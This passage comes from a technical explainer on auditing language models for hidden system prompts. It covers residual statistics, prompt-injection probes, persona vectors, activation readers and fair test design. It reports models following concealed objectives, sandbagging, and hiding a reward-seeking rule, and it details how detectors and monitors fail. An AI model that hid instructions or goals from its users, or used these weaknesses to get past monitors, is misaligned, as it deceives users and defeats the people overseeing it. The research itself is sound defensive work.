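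To adapt the first step, an auditor needs a prediction of each visible token's activation. An auditor who has the weights can run the model on the same visible text under many ordinary system prompts and average the results. Subtracting this average removes most of the effect of the words themselves. The spread across these clean runs gives the normal amount of variation:

z = (activation − average over clean runs) ÷ standard deviation over clean runs

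The auditor calculates the average and standard deviation separately for each layer and position in the text. Layers keep adding to the residual stream, so activations tend to grow from one layer to the next, and activations at the first token are often unusually large. Without separate statistics, a few layers and positions could dominate the features. If the auditor has the full declared prompt, the clean runs are replays, and the standard deviation measures only numerical noise.

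An auditor without the weights could imitate the pixel method more directly by predicting each token's activation from the previous one and subtracting the prediction. This might erase the signal, because a hidden instruction may shift neighbouring tokens in the same direction, and the subtraction would then cancel the shift. The pixel method avoids this problem because the changes in neighbouring pixels are independent.

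Suppose a user writes "Why am I so tired", and the auditor records one of the 4,096 numbers in each token's activation at two adjacent layers. The last column shows z rounded and limited to −1, 0 or 1.

| Layer | Token | Activation | Clean average | Clean standard deviation | z | Rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Why | 6.4 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 10 | am | 1.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1 |
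| 10 | I | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 10 | so | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
| 10 | tired | 3.5 | 2.3 | 0.5 | 2.4 | 1 |
| 11 | Why | 7.0 | 7.4 | 2.0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 11 | am | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 11 | I | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 | −0.8 | −1 |
| 11 | so | 2.6 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 11 | tired | 5.1 | 3.4 | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1 |

"Why" and "am" both exceed their averages by 0.4 at layer 10, but only "am" counts as a deviation, because "Why" normally varies more.

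The auditor then counts eight pairs of adjacent tokens, four in each of the two layers, and five pairs of adjacent layers, one for each token.

| Pair of values | −1, −1 | −1, 0 | −1, 1 | 0, −1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjacent tokens | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Adjacent layers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Dividing the first row by 8 and the second by 5 makes conversations of different lengths comparable. The result is a vector of 18 features:

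(0, 0, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125, 0.25, 0, 0.125, 0.25, 0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.4)

Five tokens are too few to reveal anything, but the share of (1, 1) pairs in a longer text could be informative. If clean values of z followed a bell curve and adjacent tokens were independent, about 10% of token pairs would be (1, 1). A hidden prompt that raised every z by 0.5 would increase this to 25%, but the average of z would also reveal that shift. Co-occurrences are more useful if the prompt raises z in some stretches of text and lowers it in others, because the average might then stay near zero while (1, 1) and (−1, −1) pairs both become more common.

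The residual stream carries most of each activation into the next layer, so activations in adjacent layers will often be correlated even without a hidden prompt. The classifier has to learn how much correlation is normal.

### Too many features, too few tokens

Llama 3.1 8B has 31 pairs of adjacent layers. Computing the 18 features for each pair and each of the 4,096 numbers would produce about 2.3 million features. A photograph of 512 by 512 pixels has 262,144 pixels to count, whereas a 200-token reply has only 199 pairs of adjacent tokens at each layer. If the auditor used five values and counted groups of four, as the rich model does, there would be 625 possible combinations but only 197 groups to count.

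Random projections can reduce the number of features. DDE Lab's list includes a version of the rich model that projects neighbouring residuals onto random directions, and Activation-DiFR already compresses activations in a similar way. With eight projections per activation, the auditor would have 4,464 features. To get closer to a full rich model, the auditor could add feature sets based on other step sizes and other predictions, such as the average under customer-service prompts only.

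The auditor could also give more weight to the tokens that a hidden prompt is likely to affect. For adversarial images, Liu and colleagues simulate attacks towards several randomly chosen wrong answers and average how sensitive the attacks are to each pixel. In the same way, an auditor could place a range of plausible hidden prompts before the visible text and record which tokens change most. Weighting those tokens might help considerably, because Yao and colleagues found that missing earlier text changed a minority of tokens much more than the rest.

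Small software differences can make any of these detectors look more accurate than it is. DDE Lab warns against using one version of its feature extractor on clean images and another on altered ones, because the classifier would then partly detect the difference between the versions. An auditor could make the same mistake by recording clean activations on one server and instructed activations on another. A detector that passes a fair test may still lose accuracy on unfamiliar clean data, a problem known as cover-source mismatch.

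### Calibration

A steganalyst who has only the suspect image can sometimes construct a substitute for the clean one. Fridrich and two colleagues introduced this technique, called calibration, in 2002 to detect F5, a method that hides messages in JPEG files. A JPEG file divides an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and stores rounded frequency values for each block, and F5 changes some of these values. The steganalyst decompresses the image, crops it by four pixels in each direction, and compresses it again. The new blocks don't line up with the old ones, which removes most of the message's effect on the stored values but leaves the picture almost unchanged. The difference between the features of the two versions is evidence of a message.

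In *Calibration revisited*, Kodovský and Fridrich (2009) dispute the idea that calibration works by estimating the clean image's features, and they include a case in which calibration makes detection worse. Pevný and colleagues report that one feature set detected YASS, a hiding method designed to evade calibration, better without calibration. A reference can be useful without resembling the clean image, as long as a hidden message changes the relationship between the image being tested and its reference. Some of DDE Lab's feature sets therefore include the reference's features alongside the originals, which doubles one set from 486 features to 972 and lets the classifier learn how to compare them.

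Replaying the full declared prompt through the language model gives an almost perfect reference. If that prompt is unavailable, a run with no system prompt is a poor substitute, because ordinary system prompts also cause deviations from it.

A better reference might come from the same service. The auditor could ask the suspected supplement chatbot about tiredness and then about tax returns, and subtract each conversation's clean average. An ordinary instruction to be polite would probably affect both conversations similarly, so comparing them would cancel much of its effect. The supplement prompt should affect the conversation about tiredness more. But a harmless rule about medical advice would do the same, so the auditor would still need to know how ordinary prompts affect conversations about these two subjects.

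### Estimating how much is hidden

Quantitative steganalysis estimates the length of a hidden message. The software in DDE Lab's *Quantitative steganalysis using rich models* (2013) trains a series of small decision trees to do this, each using a different random selection of features to correct the errors left by the previous ones. It outperformed earlier estimators on five hiding methods.

Estimates of a hidden message's length are unreliable when the message is short. In *Analyzing Quantitative Detectors for Content-Adaptive Steganography*, Kaziakhmedov, Dworetzky and Fridrich studied methods that hide messages by first changing the pixels where changes are hardest to detect. Their neural network's estimate began to respond, on average, only when the message reached 0.19 bits per pixel, and it didn't rise in step with the true length until about 0.75. Some clean images also received high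 estimates because of a few unusual pixels. A language-model detector could make similar errors if a rare word or a piece of code produced unusual activations.

It is less clear what an auditor should estimate. Prompt length is a poor choice because a short prompt can have a large effect. The supplement prompt is about 20 times as long as the taco prompt, but its lowest mismatch count in the TOPLOC experiment was only about 40% higher.

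The hidden prompt's share of attention, *a*, seems more promising, but the auditor can't calculate it from the change in the activations alone. In the earlier two-token example, *a* was 0.05 and the hidden values averaged (−2, 5), but a share of 0.1 with an average of (0, 3) would have produced the same change in the output.

An auditor could estimate the size of the deviation more easily than the number of hidden words, and could use that size to decide which conversations to examine first. A sudden increase in deviation across one provider's conversations would also be worth investigating, even if the number of hidden words remained unknown.

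### Where the comparison with images fails

Senders usually encrypt a message before hiding it in an image, so it looks like random noise, and they would prefer that it had no measurable effect on the image. By contrast, an instruction in a hidden system prompt has a meaning, and the provider wants it to change the model's behaviour. Its effect may therefore be concentrated in a few tokens, such as those just before "Jack's vitamin mix", so the auditor should record the largest deviations as well as the co-occurrences.

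Features based on random directions also may not distinguish hidden prompts with different meanings. A prompt to recommend the vitamin mix and a prompt to warn against it might produce deviations of similar size in similar places, which would give nearly the same counts. The auditor could instead measure activations along directions that correspond to particular behaviours, such as promoting a product. But finding those directions requires examples of the behaviour, and a detector built on them might miss other kinds of instructions.

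*Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes how steganalysts have moved from hand-designed features to neural networks such as SRNet, which learns its own filters from images. A classifier trained directly on activations might likewise find better features than residual counts, if the auditor has enough varied examples to train it.

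## How well do trained classifiers do, and what do they really detect?

Researchers have trained many classifiers to find instructions in a model's activations, mostly to protect models from prompt injection. In a prompt injection, an attacker puts an instruction in a web page, email or other document, and the model follows it as if it came from the user. Detecting these instructions is easier than an auditor's task, because the defender can read the input that contains them.

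### Comparing activations before and after a document

Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, introduced a detector called TaskTracker. Suppose a user asks for a summary of an article, and the article contains an order to recommend Jack's vitamin mix. TaskTracker runs the model on the user's request alone and records the last token's activation. It then runs the model on the request and the article together, and subtracts:

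change = activation after the request and the document − activation after the request alone

A linear classifier then scores the change at one layer. In most experiments the researchers also used a template to ask the model to list the requests it was about to carry out, but on Mistral 7B the single-layer classifiers did as well without the template.

The dataset has more than 500,000 examples. For training, the researchers took questions and paragraphs from a reading-comprehension collection and inserted a second task, such as a trivia question, at the start, middle or end of the paragraph. The test examples contained kinds of instruction missing from the training data, including malicious requests, programming tasks and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some test documents had several paragraphs, so the classifier couldn't succeed just by noticing that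 injected documents were longer.

On all six models, the best reported layer reached an AUROC of at least 0.994, while the first layer reached only 0.62 to 0.83. In a harder test on Phi-3 3.8B, the clean documents contained the same questions as the injected ones, but as a natural part of the text ("you may be wondering"). The AUROC was 0.58 at layer 7 and 0.997 at layer 23, so activations in the later layers reflect more than the presence of a question. Abdelnabi and colleagues still consider it unclear what the activations capture.

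TaskTracker compares the model's activations before and after it reads a document, and relies on everything before the document being trusted. A hidden system prompt would influence both measurements, so subtracting one from the other would remove much of its effect. The method might still catch an instruction that arrives partway through a conversation, such as a hidden note on a help page.

If the hidden prompt was there from the start, the auditor would have to get the clean activations by replaying the declared prompt. The auditor could detect undeclared text from the replay alone, but a classifier might help tell whether that text was an instruction or something harmless.

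### Detectors without a clean baseline

*PIShield* (2025) drops the baseline and trains a linear classifier directly on the last token's residual stream. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) did the same for AI agents that read emails and files. They trained on eight combinations of application, attack and agent instructions, and tested on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the AUROC ranged from 0.934 to 0.979. They chose the layer for each model by its score on the same test, so these figures are probably slightly optimistic.

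Another of their results shows why an auditor shouldn't expect the same accuracy. They gave Qwen3-8B transcripts from the other models, and a probe on its activations detected injections about as well as the probes trained on those models' own activations. This worked because the transcripts contained the injected text, whereas a hidden system prompt would be missing from the transcript. The high scores show that a model represents an instruction it has just read, which is a weaker finding than an auditor needs.

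Detectors can also respond to different things. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) tested five methods on two models, each with 2,000 attacks and 1,000 clean prompts. On Qwen3.6-35B, *PIShield* had an AUROC of 0.898 for attacks that the model ignored but only 0.637 for attacks that it followed. Attention Tracker, which measures how far attention moves away from the user's task, had the opposite pattern, with 0.691 for ignored attacks and 0.949 for followed ones. Both patterns also appeared on Gemma 4.

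Gupta and Tembey suggest that some methods detect whether the model recognizes an order as suspicious, which may help it refuse, while others detect whether the order influences the reply. Models normally obey their system prompts, so an auditor probably needs a method that detects influence. The evidence for this distinction is still weak, since the attacks that worked may also have differed in wording or length from those that failed.

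### Directions for personas

An auditor who suspects a particular kind of persona can look for it with a persona vector, a method that Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. It requires only a description of a trait in ordinary language, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. A language model writes system prompts that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, and the target model answers the same questions under both. The persona vector at each layer is

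v = average activation over replies with the trait − average activation over replies without it

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies this method to 53 traits. For each trait, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, generated 400 replies from five pairs of system prompts and 40 questions. A second language model rated the replies, and the researchers dropped those that didn't match their system prompt.

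The auditor can then project a new activation onto the vector to measure how far it lies in the trait's direction. Suppose promotional replies average (4, 5) and neutral ones average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). Neutral replies project to 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.4 on average, and promotional ones to 6.4. A reply at (3, 2) projects to 3.4, which is 40% of the way from neutral to promotional.

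Karny and colleagues used projection scores to predict how a chatbot would behave before anyone talked to it. Measured against these scores, people misjudged 11 of 15 traits. Because the scores were taken as correct, this comparison doesn't show how well they separate one persona from another. The scores also came from the last token of the system prompt, which an auditor looking for a hidden prompt doesn't have.

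The Assistant Axis doesn't require the auditor to guess a trait. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and gave each role five system prompts and 240 questions. They averaged the activations over the replies for each role, then computed

axis = average for the default assistant − average over all the roles

This average includes only roles that the model had fully adopted. A lower projection means that the model has moved further from its usual behaviour and towards some other character.

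The axis separates theatrical characters from the default assistant well. Bards and ghosts lie near one end, and the default assistant lies almost at the other. But consultants, reviewers and tutors lie close to the default assistant, and the supplement prompt asks for a similar helpful adviser, so it might hardly change the projection. Distance along the axis also doesn't show whether a persona is harmful. "Angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the default, but the demon prompts led to more harmful replies.

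### Did the user ask for the persona?

Both projections measure only how the model is behaving, so they cannot distinguish a hidden persona from one the user requested. A user's request for a vitamin advertisement would probably raise a "promotional" score, just as the supplement prompt does.

A model can also leave its default persona without being given another one. Lu and colleagues ran conversations of up to 15 turns in which the models under study had no system prompt. The models stayed close to the default in conversations about coding and writing, but drifted away when the user described emotional problems or pressed them about their own nature. The content of the latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variance in the next reply's projection.

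An auditor who accounted for the message could therefore reduce the standard deviation of the projections by roughly a third to a half. The auditor could also replay the visible conversation without the suspected prompt. If the same persona appears in the replay, the visible text is enough to explain it. Earlier replies that already express the persona could hide the difference between the original conversation and the replay, so the first exchange is the best place to look.

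### Passing the test for the wrong reason

A probe learns whatever separates its two sets of training examples. If the sets differ in some way unrelated to the instruction, the probe may use that difference and still score well.

In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) examined this problem with the training method of Dong and colleagues. The usual clean examples come from other moments in the same attacked conversations, so they also differ from the injected ones in timing and length. They trained a classifier on seven numbers describing position in the conversation and text length, with nothing from the model. Its AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98 in applications it had seen during training, almost as high as the probes'.

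They then compared each attack with the same moment in a conversation without the injection. Across six models, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments at the default threshold. The probes also flagged 98% of harmless notices with the same formatting as an attack.

A probe can get a nearly perfect score by using this kind of shortcut. In *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026) trained a probe on a model that reads screenshots. The probe distinguished screenshots with malicious instructions in a banner from clean screenshots with an AUROC of 0.998, but it couldn't reliably tell the malicious banners from banners of scrambled letters. With only 20 test pairs, Li and colleagues couldn't rule out a moderate difference between the two kinds of banner.

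Probes for evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, have the same weakness. Researchers usually train them on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) separated format from purpose by rewriting ordinary requests as benchmark questions, for example by adding four answers to choose from. She also matched the lengths of the two original sets, since the benchmark questions had a median of 248 characters and the chats 113.

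| Prompts | Flagged as a test, usual training | Flagged as a test, paired training |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test material in conversational form | 0% | 100% |
| Ordinary requests | 0% | 0% |
| Ordinary requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe's predictions depended almost entirely on the prompt's format. Rewriting requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so structure mattered more than style. Paired training, in which both classes include both formats, corrected most of the errors. But the paired probe saw examples from all four groups during training, and its conversational test material came from a single dataset, so it may have partly learned to recognise the sources.

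A detector can also learn which model wrote a text. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues studied sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability. Their black-box detector uses numerical summaries of the model's text and no activations. It caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the honest and deceptive examples came from different models, but only 2% when they came from the same model. It also distinguished one model's honest replies from another's with high accuracy. An activation detector could fail in the same way if an auditor took instructed conversations from one version of a model and clean ones from another.

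Probes can also use wording as a shortcut. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested probes that detect harmful requests. They replaced the harmful part of each request and kept the rest, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the harmless versions as malicious. When the researchers rephrased these versions, the probes classified most of them correctly. A classifier that counted words did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. A probe for hidden prompts might similarly learn to recognise the phrase "whenever a user asks" without responding to what the instruction requires.

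### Cover-source mismatch

Steganalysts call an image with no hidden message a cover, and its source includes the camera, its settings and any later processing. A detector that has learned the noise in one camera's photographs may mistake another camera's ordinary noise for a hidden message, a problem called cover-source mismatch.

Experiments by Wang and colleagues give a direct example of this in language models. They trained probes with Alpaca, a collection of harmless requests, as the clean data. On familiar data, the probes made errors on at most 1.2% of examples. On Dolly, another collection of harmless requests, their false-positive rate was between 5% and 21%, even though the harmful requests were unchanged.

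In practice, the instructed examples often change along with the clean ones. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) combined 18 datasets of malicious and harmless prompts and trained probes with one dataset left out at a time. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) tested a classifier that reads only the text of a prompt, with three types of attack held out. Abdelnabi and colleagues tried TaskTracker on a private dataset with longer documents, other languages and subtler injections.

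| Classifier | New material | Score on familiar data | Score on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fomin, Llama 3.1 8B | A whole dataset | AUROC 0.996 | AUROC 0.912 |
| TaskTracker, Phi-3 14B | A private dataset | AUROC 0.996 | AUROC 0.934 |
| *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* | Three types of attack | Accuracy 100% | Accuracy 75.5% |

Fomin found a likely reason for the loss. A separate classifier, using features derived from the activations, could identify which dataset a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Six of the datasets were entirely malicious and five were entirely harmless, so recognising the dataset was often enough to classify the prompt. But the loss was also large for datasets that contained both kinds of prompt. Several standard remedies, including giving some examples more weight, did not eliminate the loss.

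More varied training data can help. Retraining TaskTracker on data like the private dataset raised its AUROC on that dataset from 0.934 to 0.989. An auditor could similarly retrain a detector on clean conversations from the service under investigation, but would first need to know that they were clean. If the provider had already added the supplement prompt to all of them, the detector would learn to classify conversations with that prompt as clean.

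### Designing a fair test

Suppose an auditor wants a detector for hidden prompts that promote products. If the test compares the supplement prompt with no prompt, the detector could pass by using any of the shortcuts described above. A better test includes cases that share some of the supplement prompt's features but promote nothing, and a case that promotes a product in different words.

| Test case | Should the detector flag it? | What a wrong answer would suggest |
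|---|---|---|
| A system prompt of the same length about a shop's opening hours | No | It detects extra text |
| An order to suggest seeing a pharmacist whenever health comes up | No | It detects any instruction, or any mention of health |
| No hidden prompt, but a user who asks about vitamins | No | It detects the visible subject |
| A differently worded order to recommend a brand of mattress | Yes | It recognises only familiar topics or wording |

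The prompts should have the same number of tokens, because that number determines how far a prompt shifts the positions of later text. They should also be run with the same chat template, model version and server.

Training data should include harmless instructions, as should test data. Kale and Vishwanath added clean moments and harmless notices to their training data, both matched to the attacks. In familiar applications, false alarms on clean moments then fell from a median of 80% to 17%, and those on the notices from 98% to 11%. In new applications, however, this probe flagged only 58% of attacks without special formatting, compared with 95% for the usual probe.

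The auditor should also keep the visible text the same in both classes, as *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) does in training. Each example pairs a factual statement with either an honest or a dishonest system prompt. The researchers insert the statement as the model's reply and train the probe to identify which prompt preceded it. They leave out the last five tokens of the reply so that the probe can't simply learn whether the statement is true. The same design would work with identical replies placed after either the supplement prompt or a matched harmless one.

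A random split doesn't show whether a classifier works on unseen topics and templates, because many test prompts may closely resemble training prompts. In the random test split of *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. The auditor should keep whole subjects, such as all financial products, and whole families of wording out of the training data and use them for testing. If one language model wrote all the prompts, the auditor should add test prompts from another author. The auditor should also run the same test on a classifier given only the visible text and its length. If a probe does no better than that classifier, the test hasn't shown that the activations helped.

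Finally, the auditor should set the threshold on clean data and report how many instructed cases the detector catches at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 1%. The auditor should also report the false-positive rate separately for each type of clean case, because the rates can differ widely. When Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds that flagged 1% of normal text in the training applications, the usual probe flagged a median of 22% of the harmless notices in those applications, while the probe with matched training data flagged 2%.

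Measuring such a low rate takes many clean examples. At the 95% confidence level, a detector that raises no false alarms on 100 independent clean cases could still have an actual false-positive rate of almost 3%. It takes about 300 cases without a false alarm to show that the rate is below 1%. For a hidden-prompt detector, these should be 300 different system prompts, not 300 conversations under one prompt.

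## Can an auditor read what the instruction says?

A probe's output is limited to the labels its designer gave it, and a mismatch in a replay doesn't reveal the hidden text. An auditor with no list of candidates needs a tool that can write its own description of that text. Researchers have tried to build such tools by training language models, called activation readers, to take another model's activations as input and describe them in words.

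### Asking questions about activations

LatentQA, which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced in 2024, treats the problem as question answering. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) reuses and describes LatentQA's training data, which consist of synthetic conversations in which a system prompt tells the assistant to adopt a personality, such as a pirate's, or to obey some constraint. Each example pairs activations from a conversation with a question ("What is the assistant's tone?") and the right answer ("Formal and professional"), and the model reading the activations learns to give that answer. Some examples use activations from the system prompt itself. Others use only those from the user's message, with or without the reply, which is closer to what an auditor would have.

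Karvonen and colleagues trained readers on a wider variety of tasks and called them Activation Oracles. Besides the questions about system prompts, an oracle learns to answer yes-or-no questions about a text and to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations it receives. The full training set has about a million examples. Training an oracle for the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B took only ten hours on one GPU.

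The oracle's input contains a placeholder token for each activation, followed by the question. An auditor might write "Layer 18: ? ? ? What is the assistant supposed to recommend?", where each of the first three question marks is a placeholder. After the oracle's second layer, the software changes the vector at each placeholder:

new vector = h + ‖h‖ × v ÷ ‖v‖

Here *h* is the oracle's own vector at the placeholder, *v* is the activation from the model under study, and ‖h‖ is the length of *h*. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (0, 20), then ‖h‖ is 5 and the direction of *v* is (0, 1), so the new vector is (3, 4) + 5 × (0, 1) = (3, 9). An activation of (0, 2) would give the same result, because the formula uses only the direction of *v*. The oracle then answers the question as an ordinary language model would.

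In the test closest to a hidden prompt, the model received an encoded instruction that it had learned to follow but not reveal. The oracle answered correctly 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. But the oracle received activations from the whole input, including the encoded instruction's tokens.

### Describing an activation without a question

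A question can suggest its own answer. For example, an oracle asked to name the recommended product may name one even if the model received no instruction to recommend any. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that needs no question and no examples with known answers.

An autoencoder is a system that compresses its input and then rebuilds it. In a natural language autoencoder, the compressed form is a short English text. One model, the describer, turns an activation into a description, and a second model, the reconstructor, turns the description back into a vector. Both start as copies of the model under study. Training tries to reduce

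error = ‖activation − reconstruction‖²

For each activation, the describer writes several descriptions and the reconstructor converts each into a vector. Training makes the descriptions with the smallest reconstruction errors more likely and adjusts the reconstructor to bring its vectors closer to the original activations. If an activation from the supplement chatbot contains information about the product, "health advice that will mention a vitamin brand" should lead to a better reconstruction than "health advice", so training should favor descriptions that include the brand.

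This error can be low even if the description is unreadable or false. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started from plain copies of the model, the describer wrote nonsense. They therefore first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation, then penalised the describer for moving too far from the style of those summaries.

The measure of success was the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstructor's error to the error from always guessing the average activation. If guessing the average gives an error of 1.0 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the fraction is 0.7. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

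In one example, the system prompt implied that Claude Opus 4.6 would earn a reward for even numbers, while the user asked for an odd one. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward did appear in the descriptions. Information about the reward was strong at the last character of the reward rule, a token that an auditor without access to the prompt wouldn't have. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

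Autoencoders take a lot of compute to use, because the describer writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged the activations of neighbouring tokens and described the average. This helped when the relevant information was present throughout a passage, but hurt when it was concentrated in a few tokens, as the trace of a hidden prompt may well be.

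### Training PRISM to list instructions

A system prompt usually contains several instructions, and a one-sentence summary can easily leave out the one that matters. Gressel and colleagues designed PRISM to list them all. PRISM uses the weights of the model under study, Qwen3.5-9B, plus a small set of trained adjustments. It receives that model's residual-stream activations from layer 16 for the last 128 tokens of the reply. A trained matrix converts each activation into the kind of vector the model normally gets for a word, and these 128 vectors form the start of PRISM's input. PRISM then writes a bulleted list without being asked a question.

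The training set has about 280,000 prompts, mostly ordinary requests and prompts with several explicit constraints. It contains no concealed objectives or planted instructions. Qwen3.5-9B wrote the reference list of instructions for each prompt, and a human check of 180 entries found 176 correct.

In the first stage of training, PRISM learns to reproduce the reference lists word for word. This penalises a correct instruction if the wording differs, and it doesn't distinguish between missing an instruction and inventing one. The second stage therefore uses reinforcement learning. PRISM writes six lists from the same activations, and another language model, the judge, compares each one with the reference list:

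coverage = true instructions that match an entry ÷ all true instructions

hallucination = entries with no basis ÷ all entries

reward = coverage − 0.4 × hallucination − length penalty

Training then raises the probability of the lists that scored above the average of the six. Coverage has more weight because an auditor can see and check an invented instruction but won't know about a missed one. The length penalty applies to lists with more than 1.5 times or fewer than half as many entries as the reference list.

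The supplement prompt contains roughly four instructions: mention Jack's vitamin mix when health comes up, explain how it suits the user, be honest, and avoid sounding too promotional. Suppose PRISM lists "promote a health product", "avoid a sales tone" and "answer in French", and the reply is in English. The judge would probably give the first entry half credit, because it leaves out the product's name, and the second full credit. Coverage is then 1.5 ÷ 4, or 0.375. The third entry has no basis, so hallucination is 1 ÷ 3, or about 0.33, and the reward is 0.375 − 0.4 × 0.33, or about 0.24.

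### How much PRISM recovers

Gressel and colleagues tested PRISM on 1,000 new cases in four equal groups. In the group with concealed objectives, the prompt gives the assistant a respectable role, a secret goal and orders to hide that goal. In the group with planted instructions, the instruction is inside a document, email or other material that the model reads. The table shows coverage. The researchers retrained the two older kinds of reader on Qwen3.5-9B for a fair comparison.

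| Reader | Ordinary requests | Role and style constraints | Concealed objectives | Planted instructions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 0.977 | 0.761 | 0.646 | 0.685 | 0.767 |
| PRISM before reinforcement learning | 0.971 | 0.661 | 0.599 | 0.531 | 0.691 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.898 | 0.398 | 0.417 | 0.429 | 0.536 |
| LatentQA | 0.767 | 0.311 | 0.366 | 0.325 | 0.442 |
| GPT-5.5, reading only the reply | 0.919 | 0.444 | 0.461 | 0.536 | 0.590 |

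These figures count every instruction in the prompt, including harmless ones. When the researchers counted only the instructions that expressed or protected the secret goal, PRISM's coverage was 0.844, compared with 0.556 for GPT-5.5 and 0.436 for the Activation Oracle. GPT-5.5, which had no access to the activations, covered more on average than either of the older readers, so an auditor can't assume that a reader's output adds to what the text shows.

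The cases with secret goals or planted orders also favoured the readers, because Gressel and colleagues kept only those in which the model followed the instruction. They did this because the model rarely complied with such instructions. On two public test sets of malicious and deceptive prompts, Qwen3.5-9B complied in none of 1,500 cases and in 9 of 300. PRISM still covered 0.615 and 0.871 of the malicious or deceptive instructions in those conversations, so it can recover an instruction that the model doesn't obey.

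But a model that refuses an instruction is still reacting to it, and often mentions what it is refusing to do. When a user asks the supplement chatbot about a tax return, the model neither follows the vitamin instruction nor refuses it. PRISM's tests don't isolate cases like this, and coverage in them could be much lower than 0.844.

PRISM's coverage depended partly on how much of the reply it read, falling from 0.767 to 0.528 when it had only the last 16 tokens. It was 0.794 for the first 128 tokens and between 0.66 and 0.71 for later stretches, although fewer replies were long enough to include those. Coverage also varied between models, averaging 0.709 for the Gemma-2-9B version of PRISM and 0.617 for the Ministral-3-8B version, which reached only 0.371 on prompts with concealed objectives.

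The same judge supplied the training rewards and the test scores, so PRISM might have learned to satisfy that particular judge. To check this, Gressel and colleagues had GPT-5.5 score the same lists. PRISM's average coverage dropped to 0.735, still well above the Activation Oracle's 0.503. PRISM's hallucination rate rose from 0.020 to 0.051.

### Does PRISM read the prompt or the reply?

PRISM's activations come only from the reply, but information from the prompt can reach them through the model's internal state or through the reply's text. To compare the two routes, the researchers kept each reply fixed and recomputed its activations in two altered settings.

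| How the activations were computed | Coverage, all cases | Coverage, concealed objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.767 | 0.646 |
| Reply tokens can't attend to the prompt | 0.538 | 0.328 |
| Neutral text replaces the user's message | 0.443 | 0.227 |

With attention blocked, PRISM's only information about the prompt came from the words of the reply, but it still recovered more than half of the instructions. Recovery fell more for concealed objectives, which is consistent with the reply containing less information about them.

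Gressel and colleagues reject attributing 0.538 of the coverage to the reply's wording and the other 0.229 to direct attention to the prompt, because PRISM was not trained on such altered activations. Some of the drop may come from PRISM handling unfamiliar input poorly. If the block also covered the opening marker, which normally receives much of the attention, it would have disturbed the activations in ways unrelated to the instructions.

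The last row of the table gives another reason for caution. Here the researchers removed the user's message but kept the system turn. They describe the secret goals as coming from system prompts, so the goals should mostly have remained available. Yet coverage fell further than when they blocked attention to the whole prompt. Unfamiliar activations, or the odd pairing of a neutral message with an unrelated reply, could explain this. Gressel and colleagues therefore treat both settings as tests of robustness and don't claim to have shown which instructions shaped the reply.

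### Vague answers and confident mistakes

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) reports that oracles often give answers too vague to check, and confidently invent details when pressed for specifics. They can also succeed by reconstructing the text near an activation and answering from that, a problem known as text inversion. For example, an oracle might correctly answer that the supplement chatbot recommends vitamins by reconstructing the chatbot's reply, without detecting the hidden instruction.

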